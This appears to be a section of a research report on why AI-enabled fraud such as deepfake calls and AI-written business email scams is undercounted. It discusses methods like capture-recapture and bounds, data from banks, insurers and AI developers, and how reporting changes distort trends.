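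The estimate of 1.24 million victims is hard to believe. The average loss in the 2025 complaints was about $117,000, so the same average across all the estimated victims would imply losses of about $145 billion in a year. The victims who did not complain must have either lost far less or been far fewer than estimated. People who lose their savings are probably much more likely to complain than typical victims of mass-market fraud, in which case the 4.8% reporting rate is too low. That rate would also be a poor guide to companies, since about 10% of affected firms go to the police.

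Mengesha and colleagues also asked whether the scams were becoming more successful or just more common. Because security companies report steep rises in attempted deepfake fraud, the researchers thought it more likely than not that attempts were growing faster than losses. They declined to classify the trend, however, because the data on both attempts and losses were too unreliable. For voice cloning, they only outlined a way to estimate how many people are at risk, by combining census data on age with surveys of how often people encounter scams.

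American manufacturers and operators of driverless cars must report certain crashes, and these rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. But the cars' mileage more than tripled, so reported crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. Nobody has a comparable record for deception, either of successful frauds or of attempts.

### Counting cases that appear on two lists

If two organizations each held a list of fraud victims, a method called capture–recapture could estimate how many victims are on neither list. Ecologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how many cases of a disease their records miss.

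In an invented example, police have records of 120 companies deceived by cloned voices in a year and insurers have records of 80, with 24 companies on both lists. The police therefore know about 24 of the insurers' 80 cases, or 30%. If they know about 30% of all cases, the total is 120 ÷ 0.30, or 400. The two lists together contain 176 different companies, so 224 are missing from both. Because the overlap is only 24 companies, chance alone could put the total between about 290 and 510.

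The method assumes that being on one list doesn't change a company's chance of being on the other. This is often wrong for fraud. If insurers refuse to pay until the victim has called the police, the lists will overlap too much. An overlap of 48 would give an estimate of 200, half the true figure in this example. The overlap can also be too small, if companies that get their money back from a bank or insurer see no reason to call the police. An overlap of 12 would give an estimate of 800.

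Companies that tell nobody would not appear on any list, so the method would count only the victims who might have told someone, however many lists researchers compare. A third list would at least help researchers detect whether the other two depend on each other.

Matching the AI Incident Database against the OECD monitor would make the coverage look far more complete than it is. Both rely on news reports and, as Mengesha and colleagues note, probably share many sources, so they would overlap heavily. A better second list would come from the criminals, like the one the FBI obtained from the Hive gang, because a victim's wish for privacy doesn't affect it. Matching would also require company names, but the FBI publishes only totals.

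### Bounds that assume nothing

A researcher can put bounds on the true figure by calculating it under the two most extreme assumptions about the missing cases. The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind for incomplete data, and Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, suggest using them with incident databases. For the FBI's figures, the bounds are too wide to be useful. If the 135 complaints did involve AI and nothing is known about the rest, the share of BEC complaints that involved AI lies between 0.5% and 100%.

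Better data would narrow the bounds without adding assumptions. Suppose investigators picked 400 BEC complaints at random and examined the emails, recordings and accounts behind each. They might find that 60 involved AI and 190 did not, and be unable to settle the other 150. The share involving AI would then be between 15% (60 ÷ 400), if none of the unsettled cases involved it, and 52.5% (210 ÷ 400), if all of them did. Sampling error would widen this to roughly 11% to 57%, a fivefold range instead of the twentyfold range assumed for A. The FBI could do this with complaints it already holds, but it would have to act while victims still had the evidence.

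### What surveys, banks, insurers and AI developers could add

A victim survey can measure r better than A, because a respondent knows whether the firm called the police but may not know whether a chatbot wrote the email. The survey would also need to be very large. If one firm in 100 lost money to BEC in a year and AI played a part in 14% of those cases, a sample of 3,477 businesses, the size of the Home Office's, would include about five victims of AI-enabled fraud. Finding 100 victims would require surveying about 71,000 firms.

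Banks can help estimate the reporting rate, r, because they must report suspected crimes even when the customer wants to keep quiet. A regulator could compare a sample of banks' reports of business email compromise (BEC) with complaints filed with the FBI and see how many victims appear in both. But a bank sees the payment and rarely the message that prompted it, so its records reveal little about whether AI was used.

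Insurers see the loss and, in large claims, an investigation of how it happened. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared database of AI incidents that would combine public records with insurers' private ones. It also proposes that insurers encourage or require forensic reports before settling major claims, which would counter lawyers' advice to write nothing down. The paper mainly addresses damage by AI agents that companies deploy themselves, so the database would also need to cover AI used by outsiders. It would still miss uninsured firms and losses below the deductible.

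AI developers have evidence of misuse that victims can't see. Mengesha and colleagues cite figures that Anthropic gave Verizon on 793 malicious users of its models between March 2025 and February 2026. The median user sought help with about 15 different attack techniques. A developer's logs could show how often criminals ask for fake invoices or fake messages from executives, but not whether anyone paid. They also don't cover models that criminals run on their own computers.

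### What the gap does to trends

Some conclusions don't depend on the size of the gap. The FBI's 135 complaints are almost certainly an undercount, because the figure could be complete only if every victim had reported and criminals had used AI in just 0.5% of frauds. BEC overall probably grew in 2025. Complaints to the FBI rose by 16%, and BetaNews' *BEC attacks up 15 percent in 2025 and getting more sophisticated* reports a similar rise in activity seen by the security company LevelBlue, whose data doesn't depend on victims reporting to the FBI. The rise among organizations may have been smaller than 16%, because complaints from people aged 60 or over rose by 38% and all other complaints by 11%.

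Trends in AI-enabled fraud are hard to judge. The number of recorded cases is the true number multiplied by the share that victims report and by the share of those reports that recognize the AI. If both shares stay the same from year to year, recorded cases rise and fall in proportion to real ones. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this to estimate trends, but warn that it fails when reporting habits change or the counts are very small. Their software gives no trend if it finds fewer than three matching incidents in either of the periods being compared.

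Suppose the FBI records 270 AI-related BEC complaints for 2026, twice the 135 it recorded for 2025. Criminals may have used AI twice as often, or the share of victims who recognize it may have risen from 4% to 8%, which could easily happen after a year of news stories about deepfakes. Staff and victims may also have become more used to mentioning AI, since the FBI began recording its use only recently. A small change would be even harder to interpret, because a count of 135 can vary by about 23 either way through chance.

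Changes in how people report crime can obscure real changes in crime. APWG, an industry group that collects reports of phishing, counted 81,710 phishing email campaigns in the third quarter of 2025, 35,583 in the first quarter of 2026 and 83,951 in the second. It notes that email systems sometimes stop users from forwarding phishing emails to it. Phishing websites, which it counts separately, rose by only 10% between the first and second quarters of 2026. Phishing complaints to the FBI from people aged 60 or over rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 23,252 in 2024 and 48,064 in 2025. The eightfold rise in 2024 probably reflects changes in how people filed or classified complaints more than changes in crime.

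A new law can have the same effect, as compulsory breach notification did in Australia. If a country began requiring firms to report fraudulent payments, fraud would appear to surge in the first year. Researchers could limit the problem by following a group whose reporting rules hadn't changed, or by examining a random sample of complaints the same way each year.

Comparisons between types of crime are also unreliable. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud mention AI about 11 times as often as those about business email compromise. This doesn't mean that investment fraudsters use AI 11 times as often, because a fake video of a celebrity is much easier to recognize as AI-generated than a well-written email.

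An incident database can blur a trend further by recording it as one event. OECD's *AI Now Generates Majority of Global Spam and Malicious Emails* (2025) is a single entry in the monitor, based on news of the Barracuda study, but it covers an unknown number of emails. Its title is also misleading for BEC, where the study found that only 14% of emails were AI-generated.

### Which cases are missing most

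A single multiplier hides large differences between kinds of deception. Suppose, again using invented numbers, that criminals defraud 100 firms through fake video calls. Half of the firms report it, and 80% of those recognize the AI, so 40 cases enter the records. Criminals also defraud 10,000 firms with fake invoices that AI helped to write. A fifth of these firms report it, but only 1% of those mention AI, so 20 cases enter the records. The video calls appear twice as common as the invoices, although they are actually a hundredth as common. The multiplier needed to get from recorded cases to actual cases is 2.5 for the video calls and 500 for the invoices.

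Fake invoices and changed bank details are probably the largest group of missing business email compromise cases, since the text gives no sign of AI and firms often discover the fraud late. Phone calls with cloned voices are likely to be missing less often, since a call to the real executive will expose the fake. Without a recording, though, the victim may blame a human impersonator. Cases at small firms outside the English-speaking world are likely to be missing from the incident databases, which overrepresent events that English-language journalists cover.

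The calculation leaves out deceptions that victims never discover, such as hiring a fake employee or giving data to an impostor. These cases aren't in N, and no value of r can account for them because r covers only deceptions that victims notice. Counting them would require looking for them, for example by checking the identities of a random sample of remote staff.
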